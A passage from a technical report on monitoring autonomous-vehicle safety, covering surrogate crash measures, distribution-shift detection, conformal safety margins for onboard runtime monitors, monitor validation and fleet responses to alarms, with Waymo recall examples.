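The fleet in the example can detect a doubling of near misses in three days because near misses are common. At Waymo's pooled rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same fleet would need roughly three months to detect a doubling of injury crashes, even using CUSUM set to give about one false alarm a year.

Near misses and hard stops are surrogate events, which are useful only if their relationship to crashes is stable. If the fleet usually has 150 near misses for every injury crash, the developer has to assume that the ratio will stay close to 150 after conditions change. The fleet would have about 35 injury crashes a year, enough to check the ratio overall but far too few to check it in fog or snow.

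The number of recorded hard stops can even fall as the risk of a crash rises. Suppose the fleet's software records a hard stop whenever a car decelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared. On ice, the tyres may not have enough grip to slow the car that quickly, so the count falls just as driving becomes more dangerous. In fog, a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so no hard stop is recorded. New software can also lower the count without preventing any more crashes, for instance by braking earlier and more gently.

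It helps to use several surrogates that would fail for different reasons. For example, the smallest distance to another road user doesn't depend on how hard the car braked, although it does depend on the car detecting that road user. Every crash should also count as a check on the ratio of near misses to crashes. If three injury crashes occur in snow after 50 near misses there, the usual ratio doesn't apply to snow.

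### When labels are missing or late

Sometimes the events are frequent enough but nobody has labelled them. A fleet may record thousands of sudden stops a week, and a person has to watch each video to decide whether the stop prevented a collision or was a reaction to a plastic bag. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use labels that arrive late or in batches, but it can't raise an alarm until they arrive.

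*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several signals that need no labels, such as the distance between new scenes and the training data, and the perception software's confidence in its outputs. These can give an early warning, but they mostly measure how unfamiliar a scene is. A network can produce wrong outputs with high confidence, and it can perform well on scenes unlike those in its training data.

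Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) get closer to measuring harm in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors, choose a cut-off that picks out the cases with large errors, and monitor how many cases are above it.

Suppose the second model flags 10 per cent of scenes in the labelled reference data, and 2 of those 10 percentage points are false flags. If it later flags 15 per cent of scenes, the developer subtracts the 2 points and infers that at least 13 per cent have large errors, before allowing for chance. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if false flags haven't become more common. If snow makes the second model flag many scenes that the first one handles well, the alarm will be false. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. If the first model starts to fail in a way that the second can't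 recognise, the share of flagged scenes stays at 10 per cent and there is no alarm.

On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts that the same test could find with true labels, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. On natural differences between American states and years in census data, it detected only 48 per cent of harmful shifts, but just 2 per cent of its alarms were false. A fleet operator could treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

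With a few true labels, the developer can drop the assumption about the second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a model label most of the data and use a small sample of true labels to correct it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

risk = average predicted loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − predicted loss) on labelled cases

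Suppose a model labels 14 per cent of a week's sudden stops as dangerous. Reviewers watch 100 other stops from that week and judge 12 dangerous, whereas the model labels 15 of the same 100 as dangerous. The correction is −3 percentage points, so the estimate is 11 per cent. The correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is, but only a good model makes the estimate more precise.

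The correction requires the reviewed stops to be a random sample from the same period. If reviewers watch only the stops that passengers complained about, it will be wrong. The method also can't make up for how rare some events are, because a sample of 100 stops will almost never include a serious crash.

The gains so far are modest. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on increasingly noisy photographs, using one true label and 15 predicted ones at each step. The risk passed the limit at step 600, and their alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 when they used only the true labels. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. They allowed a fairly high 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. Their method also tracks the running average, so a long good record would delay its alarm as well.

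### Learning which change to look for

All of these methods require the developer to choose in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a monitor that learns this from the incoming data. At each step, a classifier learns to tell recent observations from earlier ones, and the monitor uses it to bet on the next observation. The bet wins if the classifier scores that observation as more "recent" than the average item in a fixed set collected before monitoring began. The monitor chooses each bet before the observation arrives, so learning from past data doesn't make the bet unfair.

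In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52 to 88 per cent. A version of the monitor that used a language model to suggest possible changes soon generated, on its own, a question about ambiance. A similar monitor for a fleet might detect that the cars are encountering more faded lane markings, even if no one had thought to count them.

The guarantee on false alarms is approximate and improves as the fixed set grows. Sets of only 30 items worked well in the tests, but 30 driving scenes could hardly represent every hour, street and season. If they all came from dry afternoons, the first wet night would look like a change. The method also assumes independent observations.

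More importantly, a learning monitor detects any change, harmful or not. Zhou and colleagues also monitored clinical notes drafted by an AI system before and after a known update. The learning monitors detected the update much faster than fixed ones, but many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes. A fleet developer would still need to test separately whether a detected change increases risk.

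Researchers have tried few of these methods on driving data:

| Method | Tested on driving data? | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier test for changed inputs (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Road tests |
| Change-point analysis of incidents (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*) | Yes | Monthly incident records |
| Risk tracking with two bounds (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | No | Simulations, digits, photographs |
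| Test of the current risk (Timans and colleagues) | No | Outlier detection and set prediction |
| Forward and backward ranges (Shekhar and Ramdas) | No | Simulations |
| Predicted errors (Amoukou and colleagues) | No | Faces, housing, bicycle hire, credit, health, census |
| Few true labels, many predicted (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Photographs, language models, telecoms |
| Learned changes (Zhou and colleagues) | No | Reviews, bird photographs, clinical notes |

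### Worse software or harder roads?

When a change detector raises an alarm, the developer has to find out whether the software or the driving conditions caused it, because the detector can't distinguish between them. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports how three change detectors responded to an update of the server software behind a parking service. All three reacted, and the combined alarm came about ten minutes after the update. A sudden rush of customers might also have triggered them.

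The simplest check is to compare the rates within each condition. Suppose an old release drove 10 million miles in a dry season, a new one drove 10 million in a wet season, and the overall rate of near misses rose from 99 to 166 per million miles.

| Condition | Old release: million miles | Near misses | New release: million miles | Near misses expected at old rates | Near misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
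| City streets | 7.0 | 840 | 6.0 | 720 | 731 |
| Freeways | 2.9 | 87 | 3.0 | 90 | 86 |
| Heavy rain | 0.1 | 60 | 1.0 | 600 | 842 |
| All driving | 10.0 | 987 | 10.0 | 1,410 | 1,659 |

The change in the mix alone would have raised the number of near misses from 987 to 1,410. Almost all of the other 249 were in heavy rain, so the developer has little reason to investigate city streets and freeways. The expected count of 600 in heavy rain is based on only 60 events and could easily be off by 80. Even so, the excess of 242 is probably not due to chance.

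The new release may be worse in rain, or this season's rain may be heavier than the little rain the old release was driven in. If part of the fleet is still running the old release, the developer can compare the two in the same storms. If the old release's rate in heavy rain has also risen from 600 to about 840 near misses per million miles, the heavier rain caused the increase, but if its rate is still 600, the new software did.

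Adjusting for conditions helps to explain why the risk changed, but it shouldn't replace the plain risk test, which shows whether the risk is acceptable. If the new release had exactly 1,410 near misses, an adjusted monitor would raise no alarm, even though passengers would face 43 per cent more near misses per mile than before.

Three conditions describe driving only crudely. Lu and colleagues instead use a neural network to turn each scene into 64 numbers, placing similar scenes close together. They then look for groups of scenes that are more common in one period than in another. In their road tests, such groups included U-turns after a change of route, large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. They also reweighted the scenes from one week to match the mix in two later weeks. Using the reweighted data, they predicted how often uncomfortable driving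 would occur in those weeks to within 1 per cent of the true rates.

That is encouraging evidence from real roads, but discomfort is far more common than crashes, and the software version was the same throughout. Comparing releases, which is the paper's eventual aim, is harder because the 64 numbers also reflect how the car itself moved. If a new release brakes too hard, its scenes will resemble the old release's hard-braking scenes, so the method will give those old scenes more weight and make the old release look worse than it was. It will then attribute part of the new release's fault to a change in conditions. To avoid this, the developer should match scenes only on factors that the software can't affect, such as the weather, the road layout and the time of day.

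### New conditions and simultaneous changes

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning the old data must contain every kind of scene that occurs in the new data. Lu and colleagues' method sensibly omits local analysis when two datasets differ too much, but this rules out local analysis when a fleet moves to a very different city.

Overlap also fails when the fleet expands and the software changes at the same time. Suppose a developer enters a snowy city with a new release and has 300 near misses per million miles there, compared with 99 elsewhere. The snow, the streets or the software could be responsible. No statistical method can separate their effects if the old release never drove in that city and the new one never drove anywhere else.

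A developer can avoid confusing the effects of a new release with those of a new city by changing one thing at a time. It could run the new release in its existing cities for a few weeks before taking it to the new city, which would at least reveal a general fault. Or it could enter the new city with the old release and update later, unless the new release is the first one approved for snow. In that case, the developer can compare the fleet only with an outside limit, such as the local human crash rate, and it won't learn how much of the risk comes from the software.

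Fleet data can still guide testing in a new city. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) pool counts from all vehicles to update the operational profile, much as Popov's method does, and then decide where to add tests. They estimate the failure probability in a situation as 1/(2 + t) after t tests without a failure, so 98 failure-free tests give an estimate of 1 per cent. If that situation makes up 1 per cent of driving in the old city, it contributes 0.0001 to the overall failure probability. If its share in the new city is 10 per cent, it contributes 0.001, and another 900 failure-free tests would reduce that to 0.0001.

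The evaluation used data from two real cities. The approach assumes that the tests are realistic and that the developer has already listed the relevant situations, so it can't allocate tests to situations nobody has thought of. The software also has to stay the same, because each new version requires rerunning the whole process.

### Events that come in clusters

The calculations for the example fleet treat its blocks as independent, but a storm affects every car in a city at once. If m blocks from the same day have a correlation of c with one another, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent blocks by a factor of

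1 + (m − 1) × c

The example fleet drives about 143 blocks a day. With a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 3.8, so the true standard error is almost twice the calculated one. A margin calculated as 3.5 standard errors is then less than two true standard errors, which makes false alarms much more likely.

The developer could treat each day as one observation, with the share of blocks that contain a near miss as its loss. This accounts for events that affect many cars on the same day, but it leaves only seven observations a week, so alarms will usually be slower. Bad weather can also last for several days. The hypothesis of Timans and colleagues handles that kind of persistence better, because it concerns the expected loss given everything so far. If a storm on Monday makes Tuesday's expected loss exceed the limit, an alarm on Tuesday is correct. If the developer doesn't want an alarm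 for every storm, the limit can vary with the weather, but the monitor will then raise no alarm in the cases described earlier.

Counting incidents instead of vehicles helps when one fault affects several cars in the same place, although engineers should still record how many cars it affected.

### Many monitors at once

A fleet-wide average can hide a serious local problem. Dolin and colleagues make the same point about medical AI, where a good average may hide a decline for one group of patients. Suppose the example fleet drives equally often in 50 combinations of city and condition. If the risk doubles in one of them, the fleet's average risk rises only from 10 to 10.2 per cent, well within the tolerance. The developer therefore needs a monitor for each combination.

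Fifty monitors, one for each combination, would raise about one false alarm a week if each raised one a year, and engineers would soon stop taking them seriously. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds over time for each monitor separately, but not across monitors. Each monitor receives only 20 blocks a week, or 1,040 a year, so a CUSUM threshold of $1,040 limits it to about one false alarm a year. Multiplying that threshold by 50, to $52,000, limits all 50 monitors to a total of about one a year. This raises the number of blocks needed to detect a doubling of the risk only from about 270 to 420. But at 20 blocks a week, detecting a doubling in one combination takes about 21 weeks, compared with three days when the risk doubles across the whole fleet.

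Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One of these, e-BH, works with the betting tests. With 50 monitors and a limit of 5 per cent, a single monitor's wealth must reach $1,000 for it to raise an alarm by itself, but if five monitors have all reached $200, all five can raise alarms. The limit holds even when the monitors are correlated, which is important for a fleet because one storm can affect many of them. e-BH doesn't apply directly to CUSUM, because with the top-ups a large wealth is not strong evidence by itself.

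Using fewer monitors would also help. A developer could group cities with similar weather and streets under one monitor, and keep separate monitors for the conditions in which a failure would be most dangerous. Grouping makes alarms faster when the cities behave alike, but a problem in only one city may not show up in the group's average.

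## Monitoring inside the vehicle during a drive

In the example fleet, CUSUM took three days to detect a doubling of near misses. Fleet data may protect cars driving the following week, but a car heading for a flooded road at 40 mph covers 18 metres every second and needs about 40 metres to stop, even with hard braking. It needs an onboard check that reacts within a second or two.

When an on-board monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down, stop somewhere safe or ask a person for help over the mobile network. But it usually has to detect the problem itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff don't watch the vehicles continuously. They answer requests from the cars, which can reject their advice. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a car at 40 mph travels at least 5 metres while the request and answer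 are in transit, and farther while the person works out what is happening. The advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Needless requests also take up assistants' limited time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and a single event can trigger requests from many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally requested confirmation. Some froze and caused traffic jams, as Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports.

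### Detecting the unfamiliar or predicting danger

A novelty detector, or out-of-distribution detector, compares current sensor data with the software's training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. A predictive monitor forecasts where the car and other road users will be over the next few seconds and checks the forecast against a safety condition, such as a minimum distance.

Suppose the car must stay at least 5.4 metres from other vehicles, and the forecast gaps over the next five time steps are 9.0, 7.4, 6.1, 5.8 and 6.3 metres. The smallest gap exceeds the limit by 0.4 metres. This margin, called the robustness value, is positive if the car is forecast to keep the required distance and negative if it is forecast to come closer.

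In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) argue that monitors should predict danger rather than detect novelty. Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so a novelty detector raises needless alarms, and they note that needless alarms from medical monitors have led staff to stop responding. Software also usually responds to novelty by abstaining from a decision, which helps little in a moving car with no human driver.

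*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supports the first point. The researchers trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, yet the network kept the pole up. On average, it handled changes in mass well and stronger gravity worse. The degree of novelty was a poor predictor of which changes the network would handle badly.

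Familiar situations can also be dangerous. The training data will contain thousands of pedestrians stepping off the kerb, so a novelty detector is unlikely to flag another one.

A predictive monitor needs accurate inputs to make reliable forecasts. Lin and colleagues assume that theirs receives error-free data about the map, the car's state and every obstacle. If the perception software mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt, the monitor will forecast a clear road. A novelty detector might still react to the unusual reflections.

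Out-of-distribution detection can also help show that the car has left its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the data, and a detector that measures only the distance from the training data would probably miss this last case. It makes sense to run both kinds of monitor, perhaps with a milder response to a novelty alarm.

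Some monitors read the driving network's internal signals, on the theory that these reveal trouble early. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested this on a planner called VAD. A monitor that read the planner's internal signals gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success 87 per cent of the time. A monitor that used only the car's motion, its driving command and its planned path did so 92 per cent of the time. The test defined failure as a large average path error, which is a weak predictor of crashes, as the comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests showed.

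### How much margin to add

Forecasts are never exact, so a predictive monitor needs a safety margin. Conformal prediction can set this margin from past errors, without assuming anything about how the forecasting software works or how its errors are distributed.

Suppose the developer knows how much each of 99 past forecasts overestimated the spare distance. To limit misses to 5 per cent, the developer sorts these errors and uses the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the margin. If the margin is 0.9 metres, a forecast spare distance of 0.4 metres is too small and the monitor raises an alarm. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded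 up.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the old errors and the new one are equally likely in any order. Snow breaks this assumption if it makes other drivers harder to predict. An ordinary drive also breaks it, because errors a tenth of a second apart resemble each other.

Even when the assumption holds, the 5 per cent is an average over all moments, most of which are harmless, so the monitor could reach its target while missing most of the dangerous ones. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calibrating safe and unsafe cases separately. Its monitor gives the front-camera image, with the planned path drawn on it, to a general-purpose vision-language model, which predicts whether following that path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

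In a driving simulator, two models without calibration flagged 5 and 39 per cent of the paths that led to a collision. With calibration, they flagged 90 and 88 per cent, close to the target of 90, but also 52 and 44 per cent of the safe paths. Although about a sixth of the test cases were unsafe, roughly three out of four of the first model's alarms were false. If only one path in 100,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 58,000 false alarms for every true one. The test scenes were deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving may be much lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower for the alarms to be useful.

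### Adjusting the margin during the drive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the margin after every result. The monitor keeps a current setting, αₜ, which takes the place of the fixed target α when it picks the margin from the sorted errors. A lower setting gives a wider margin. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

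where errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.01, every miss lowers the setting by 0.0095 and every success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes, and the setting is stable only if the monitor misses one time in 20.

If the setting falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite. The monitor then raises an alarm whatever the forecast, and it can't miss. Above one, the opposite happens and every step counts as a miss. The setting therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and this leads to a bound on the miss rate over T steps:

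|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

Here α₁ is the initial setting. If it equals the 5 per cent target, then with a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 steps the bound is

(0.95 + 0.01) / (10,000 × 0.01) = 0.0096

So the miss rate must end up within about one percentage point of 5 per cent, however the conditions change. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take 17 minutes.

The proof tracks how misses change the monitor's setting. After 10,000 steps with exactly 500 misses, the setting ends where it began. Each miss above 500 leaves it 0.01 lower, and each miss fewer than 500 leaves it 0.01 higher. The setting starts at 0.05 and can't go below −0.01, so there can be at most 6 extra misses. It can't go above 1.01, so there can be at most 96 too few. The total is therefore between 404 and 506. Lin and colleagues use this two-sided version, which is much tighter on the dangerous side, where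 there are too many misses.

A larger step size tightens the bound and speeds up the response but makes the margin unstable. With a step size of 0.1, a single miss would take the setting from 0.05 to below zero, and the monitor would raise alarms at everything for the next nine steps. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their tests, which included forecasts of stock-market volatility. In those forecasts, a fixed margin failed badly for some shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae's in the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive margin stayed close to its target.

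### Why an average doesn't protect the critical moment

The bound limits the number of misses but not their timing. Suppose a car spends 100 seconds on an empty road, where every forecast is good. After 1,000 successes, the setting has risen from 0.05 to 0.55, and the margin is so narrow that more than half of the stored errors exceed it. If the car then turns into a crowded street, the monitor can miss 58 times in a row before the setting falls below zero, which takes almost six seconds. At 30 mph, the car would travel 78 metres in that time. The miss rate over the whole period would be 5.5 per cent, well within the guarantee.

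Delayed feedback makes this worse because a three-second forecast can be checked only after those three seconds have passed. The margin could therefore stay too narrow for another 30 steps.

A miss also counts the same whether it was harmless or nearly killed someone. Wu, Ong and colleagues call this "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026). In their version, a miss that comes with a breach of the safety condition lowers the setting by an extra amount proportional to the breach's severity. If the most serious breach counts as 11 ordinary misses, it lowers the setting by 0.11 instead of the usual 0.0095. That should shorten a run of bad errors, but it can't prevent the first one, and the guarantee still applies only to the long-run average.

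### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee for an individual forecast, provided that conditions change no more than an assumed amount. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known upper limit on the statistical distance between the calibration data and the data encountered in service. One such distance is total variation, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the two.

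If total variation is at most 3 percentage points, errors that exceed the margin 2 per cent of the time in calibration will exceed it at most 5 per cent of the time in service. Leaving aside a small-sample correction, the developer can therefore set the margin at the 98th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th. If the shift could reach 5 points, no finite margin would guarantee that 5 per cent limit.

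That is a severe restriction. In the earlier example, the share of driving on city streets fell by 10 percentage points between the dry and wet seasons, with freeways and heavy rain making up the difference. That is a total variation of 10 points, so an ordinary change of season could be too much for a 5 per cent target. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit is often not known exactly beforehand and treat it as a setting the designer chooses.

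*When Environments Shift* (2026) ties the shift to something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic traffic for the current density, and the planner uses that traffic to set its margins. This avoids guessing a limit, but it helps only with changes that the designers thought to measure and the model reproduces correctly.

### Predicting collisions in simulation

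Lin and colleagues combined the adaptive margin with a forecasting model that keeps learning. Their monitor uses the last five time steps to forecast the next five, calculates the spare distance and raises an alarm if that distance is smaller than the margin. It also saves cases with large errors, groups similar ones and trains an additional forecasting model on each group. During a drive, it picks the model that best fits the current situation.

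They tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles, with a target miss rate of 10 per cent. One was a small-scale car that drove round a square of hallways and lost 5 of its 21 lidar rays. The other was a race car whose driving software had trained with one other vehicle on the track but met up to five in the test. In the table, "caught" is the share of actual breaches of the safety distance that the monitor predicted, and "correct" is the share of alarms that were right. Warning time is measured in steps, with a maximum of five.

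| Margin | Hallway: caught | Correct | Warning | Race track: caught | Correct | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 2.9 | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 85% | 3.1 | 90% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Robust conformal | 45% | 87% | 2.8 | 77% | 71% | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | 56% | 92% | 3.1 | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| Adaptive, with further learning | 94% | 76% | 4.8 | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

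On the race track, the adaptive margin caught more breaches than the ordinary one but raised more false alarms. In the hallway, it caught no more than the ordinary one, and the large gain came from retraining the forecasting model. The margin can make up for poor forecasts only by being wide, so improving the forecasts helps more. The robust method did badly because the real shift was far larger than it allows. The estimated distances exceeded even 10 points, which rules out the robust method at this target.

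The miss rates stayed within the theoretical bounds, but the resulting safety guarantee is modest. If the monitor never raises an alarm, the car keeps its distance at least 90 per cent of the time on average, minus a correction that shrinks as the drive gets longer. That figure would be too low for a robotaxi, and a much stricter target would mean wider margins and more false alarms.

### Watching the forecasts go wrong

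*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a monitor for the software that forecasts other vehicles' movements. It measures how far those vehicles end up from their forecast positions and looks for a lasting change in the errors. Forecast errors are more closely related to harm than the novelty of an image is, though they don't predict a particular collision.

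Forecast errors rise and fall even in normal traffic, so a simple threshold on them would not work. Guo and Su found that the errors alternate between a low and a high level. The chance of switching at any step ranged from 15 per cent for cars following one another on a highway to 91 per cent in areas full of pedestrians. The monitor therefore uses pairs of consecutive errors, which show how the level changes as well as how high it is. For each block of 50 steps, it measures how much the pairs differ from the pattern in familiar data, subtracts a small allowance and adds the result to a CUSUM total. It triggers an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

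In theory, raising the threshold increases the detection delay roughly in proportion, while the guaranteed average time to a false alarm grows exponentially. This is a good tradeoff, provided the new errors differ from the old ones by more than the allowance.

The tests used recorded traffic from three public datasets, but the shifts were artificial. Guo and Su moved the recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. In one comparison at matched false-alarm rates, their monitor took 17.5 steps to detect the change, while the next best took 26.9. Across the datasets, it cut detection delays by 15 to 35 per cent. At a setting that caught 95 per cent of shifted cases, it also flagged 24 per cent of normal cases on highways and 39 per cent in dense, unstructured city traffic.

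The ranking of the methods is more informative than those delays, which call for some caution. The paper gives the average time to a false alarm as about 2, without a unit, so readers can't work out how many false alarms a car would have per hour. A worst-case delay of 17.5 steps is also hard to reconcile with a monitor that updates every 50 steps, unless the tests used the sliding window that the paper mentions in a note.

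### Validating the monitor

A monitor is also software, so the evidence for it is subject to the same requirements as the evidence for the driving system. A monitor can go out of date even if nobody edits it. If a new release of the driving system forecasts traffic differently, the stored errors used to set the monitor's margin come from software that is no longer running. The retraining that helped most in the hallway test also produces a new version of the monitor each time.

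To estimate how reliable a monitor is, the developer has to know when it was wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats each of the monitor's decisions as a choice between allowing the planned movement and intervening. The monitor can miss a danger by allowing an unsafe movement, or raise a false alarm by intervening for no reason. In one row of the paper's invented log, the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second and closing on an object 20.9 metres ahead at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor allows the planned movement, but the data that follow show that it should have intervened.

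False alarms are harder to identify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, either the braking prevented a crash or there was never any danger. To find out which, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually in a simulator, which adds its own errors. Each log entry should therefore include the inputs from before the decision, the software version and the driving conditions.

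If a log records only "failure", without separating missed dangers from false alarms, a low failure rate can hide a high rate of missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad give the example of 50,000 decisions with two missed dangers and two false alarms, an overall failure rate of 0.008 per cent. If only 20 of those decisions involved real danger, the monitor missed one danger in ten.

The paper's main result is that, under conservative Bayesian inference (the worst-case method described earlier), separating the two kinds in the log makes no difference until the monitor makes a mistake, but can make a very large difference after a single one. In the paper's example, the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor fails at most once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one mistake, and the assessor wants to know how many more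 correct decisions would restore the earlier 95 per cent confidence.

The answer is roughly 10 billion decisions if the log doesn't show which kind of mistake it was, and about 10 trillion if it does. Driving around the clock, 3,000 cars each making ten decisions a second would reach 10 billion in about four days and 10 trillion in more than ten years.

The gap arises because nearly all of a good monitor's rare mistakes might be of one kind. If a good monitor occasionally raises a false alarm but practically never misses a danger, then a missed danger is very strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't draw that conclusion, since even a good monitor fails sometimes. The figure of 10 trillion also depends on assuming that neither kind of mistake can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the assessor sets a minimum rate only for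 the two kinds combined, no number of correct decisions will restore the lost confidence.

These are worst cases, and an assessor with good evidence about each kind of mistake could justify a much smaller number. But the example shows that a cautious method doesn't make up for a log that doesn't record the kind of each mistake. When the kinds are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest. For two failures, the possible splits are two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each.

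Their model also assumes that decisions are independent, which is doubtful for decisions made a tenth of a second apart. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, a long clean run eventually lowered the worst-case confidence, because it might just mean that the car had spent a long time in easy conditions. The results hold only between significant software updates or changes in operating environment, so a retrained monitor would need a new count.

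## What to do when a monitor raises an alarm

A car that detects danger can slow down or stop by itself. When an alarm concerns the whole fleet, people have to decide what several thousand cars should do next, often before anyone knows the cause. The response usually has six steps:

1. confirm that the signal is real;
2. restrict where or when the fleet drives;
3. diagnose the cause;
4. fix it;
5. revalidate the fixed software;
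6. lift the restriction.

Companies don't always follow this order, and they sometimes skip the restriction.

### Confirm first or restrict first?

Statistical alarms can be false, so engineers start by checking the data. If a new release logs hard stops differently, the count can double overnight even though the driving hasn't changed. Engineers then watch recordings of some of the events and compare event rates across conditions and releases, which may take days.

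The developer can impose a restriction before knowing whether the alarm is real. Suppose an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, and a real fault would cause one extra injury crash every ten days. Waiting then adds an expected 0.03 injury crashes a day. If the restriction would add only 0.01 a day, by pushing trips onto other roads, the developer should impose it at once and check the alarm afterwards.

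Some events need no statistical confirmation. If one car drives into deep water, that is enough to show a fault exists, and engineers need counts only to find out how common it is.

Restrictions are quick to impose because the operator only has to change a map, a weather rule or how it dispatches cars. Nobody has to understand the fault, retrain a network or check new software for regressions. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, emergency officials can direct a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

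The dates in three of Waymo's recall filings show the difference in speed:

| Problem | Event | Restriction | Fix on all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | None listed | 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 18 May 2026 | Next day | 29 June 2026 |

### How a restriction changes the risk

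A restriction changes the operational profile, so the monitors that prompted it can then give misleading results. In the earlier invented example, closing the freeways to the fleet raised the average event rate in the dry season, although the software was the same. A ban on driving in heavy rain would lower the wet-season average from 2.35 to 1.5 events per million miles, and someone could mistake that drop for the effect of a software fix that wasn't finished. The developer therefore has to recalculate the expected rates when a restriction begins and again when it ends.

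Restricting freeway driving also shifts trips to city streets or to other cars. With the same invented rates, and without the fault, trips of 10 freeway miles have 5 expected events per million trips, compared with 16 if the car takes 8 miles of city streets instead. The restriction therefore reduces the number of events only if the freeway fault was adding more than 11 per million trips, or 1.1 per million freeway miles. Below that level, the restriction could still be justified by the severity of the events it prevents, since a car that enters a construction zone at freeway speed may kill a worker. If passengers switch to cars with human drivers, the comparison has to use the human crash rate.

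A restriction can also fail. For example, one that depends on a weather forecast fails when the forecast is wrong or when water stays on the road after the rain stops.

### A fault that showed up in the event rate

When a company recalls driving software in the United States, it reports the safety defect to NHTSA and usually fixes it with a software update, so the car rarely has to go to a garage. The company sometimes makes the fix before it files the report.

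The school-bus recall of December 2025 is the clearest case in which monitoring event rates played a part. In the filing, which NHTSA published, Waymo says its field monitoring picked up a car that, on 22 September, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers found the cause while analysing an increased rate of such events. Waymo doesn't say whether a formal statistical test revealed the increase or somebody noticed it on a chart.

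The cause shows how changing one part of the software can affect another. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which relied on predictions of what other road users would do. The feature had been harmless around stopped school buses until the release of 20 August changed how the software made those predictions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off.

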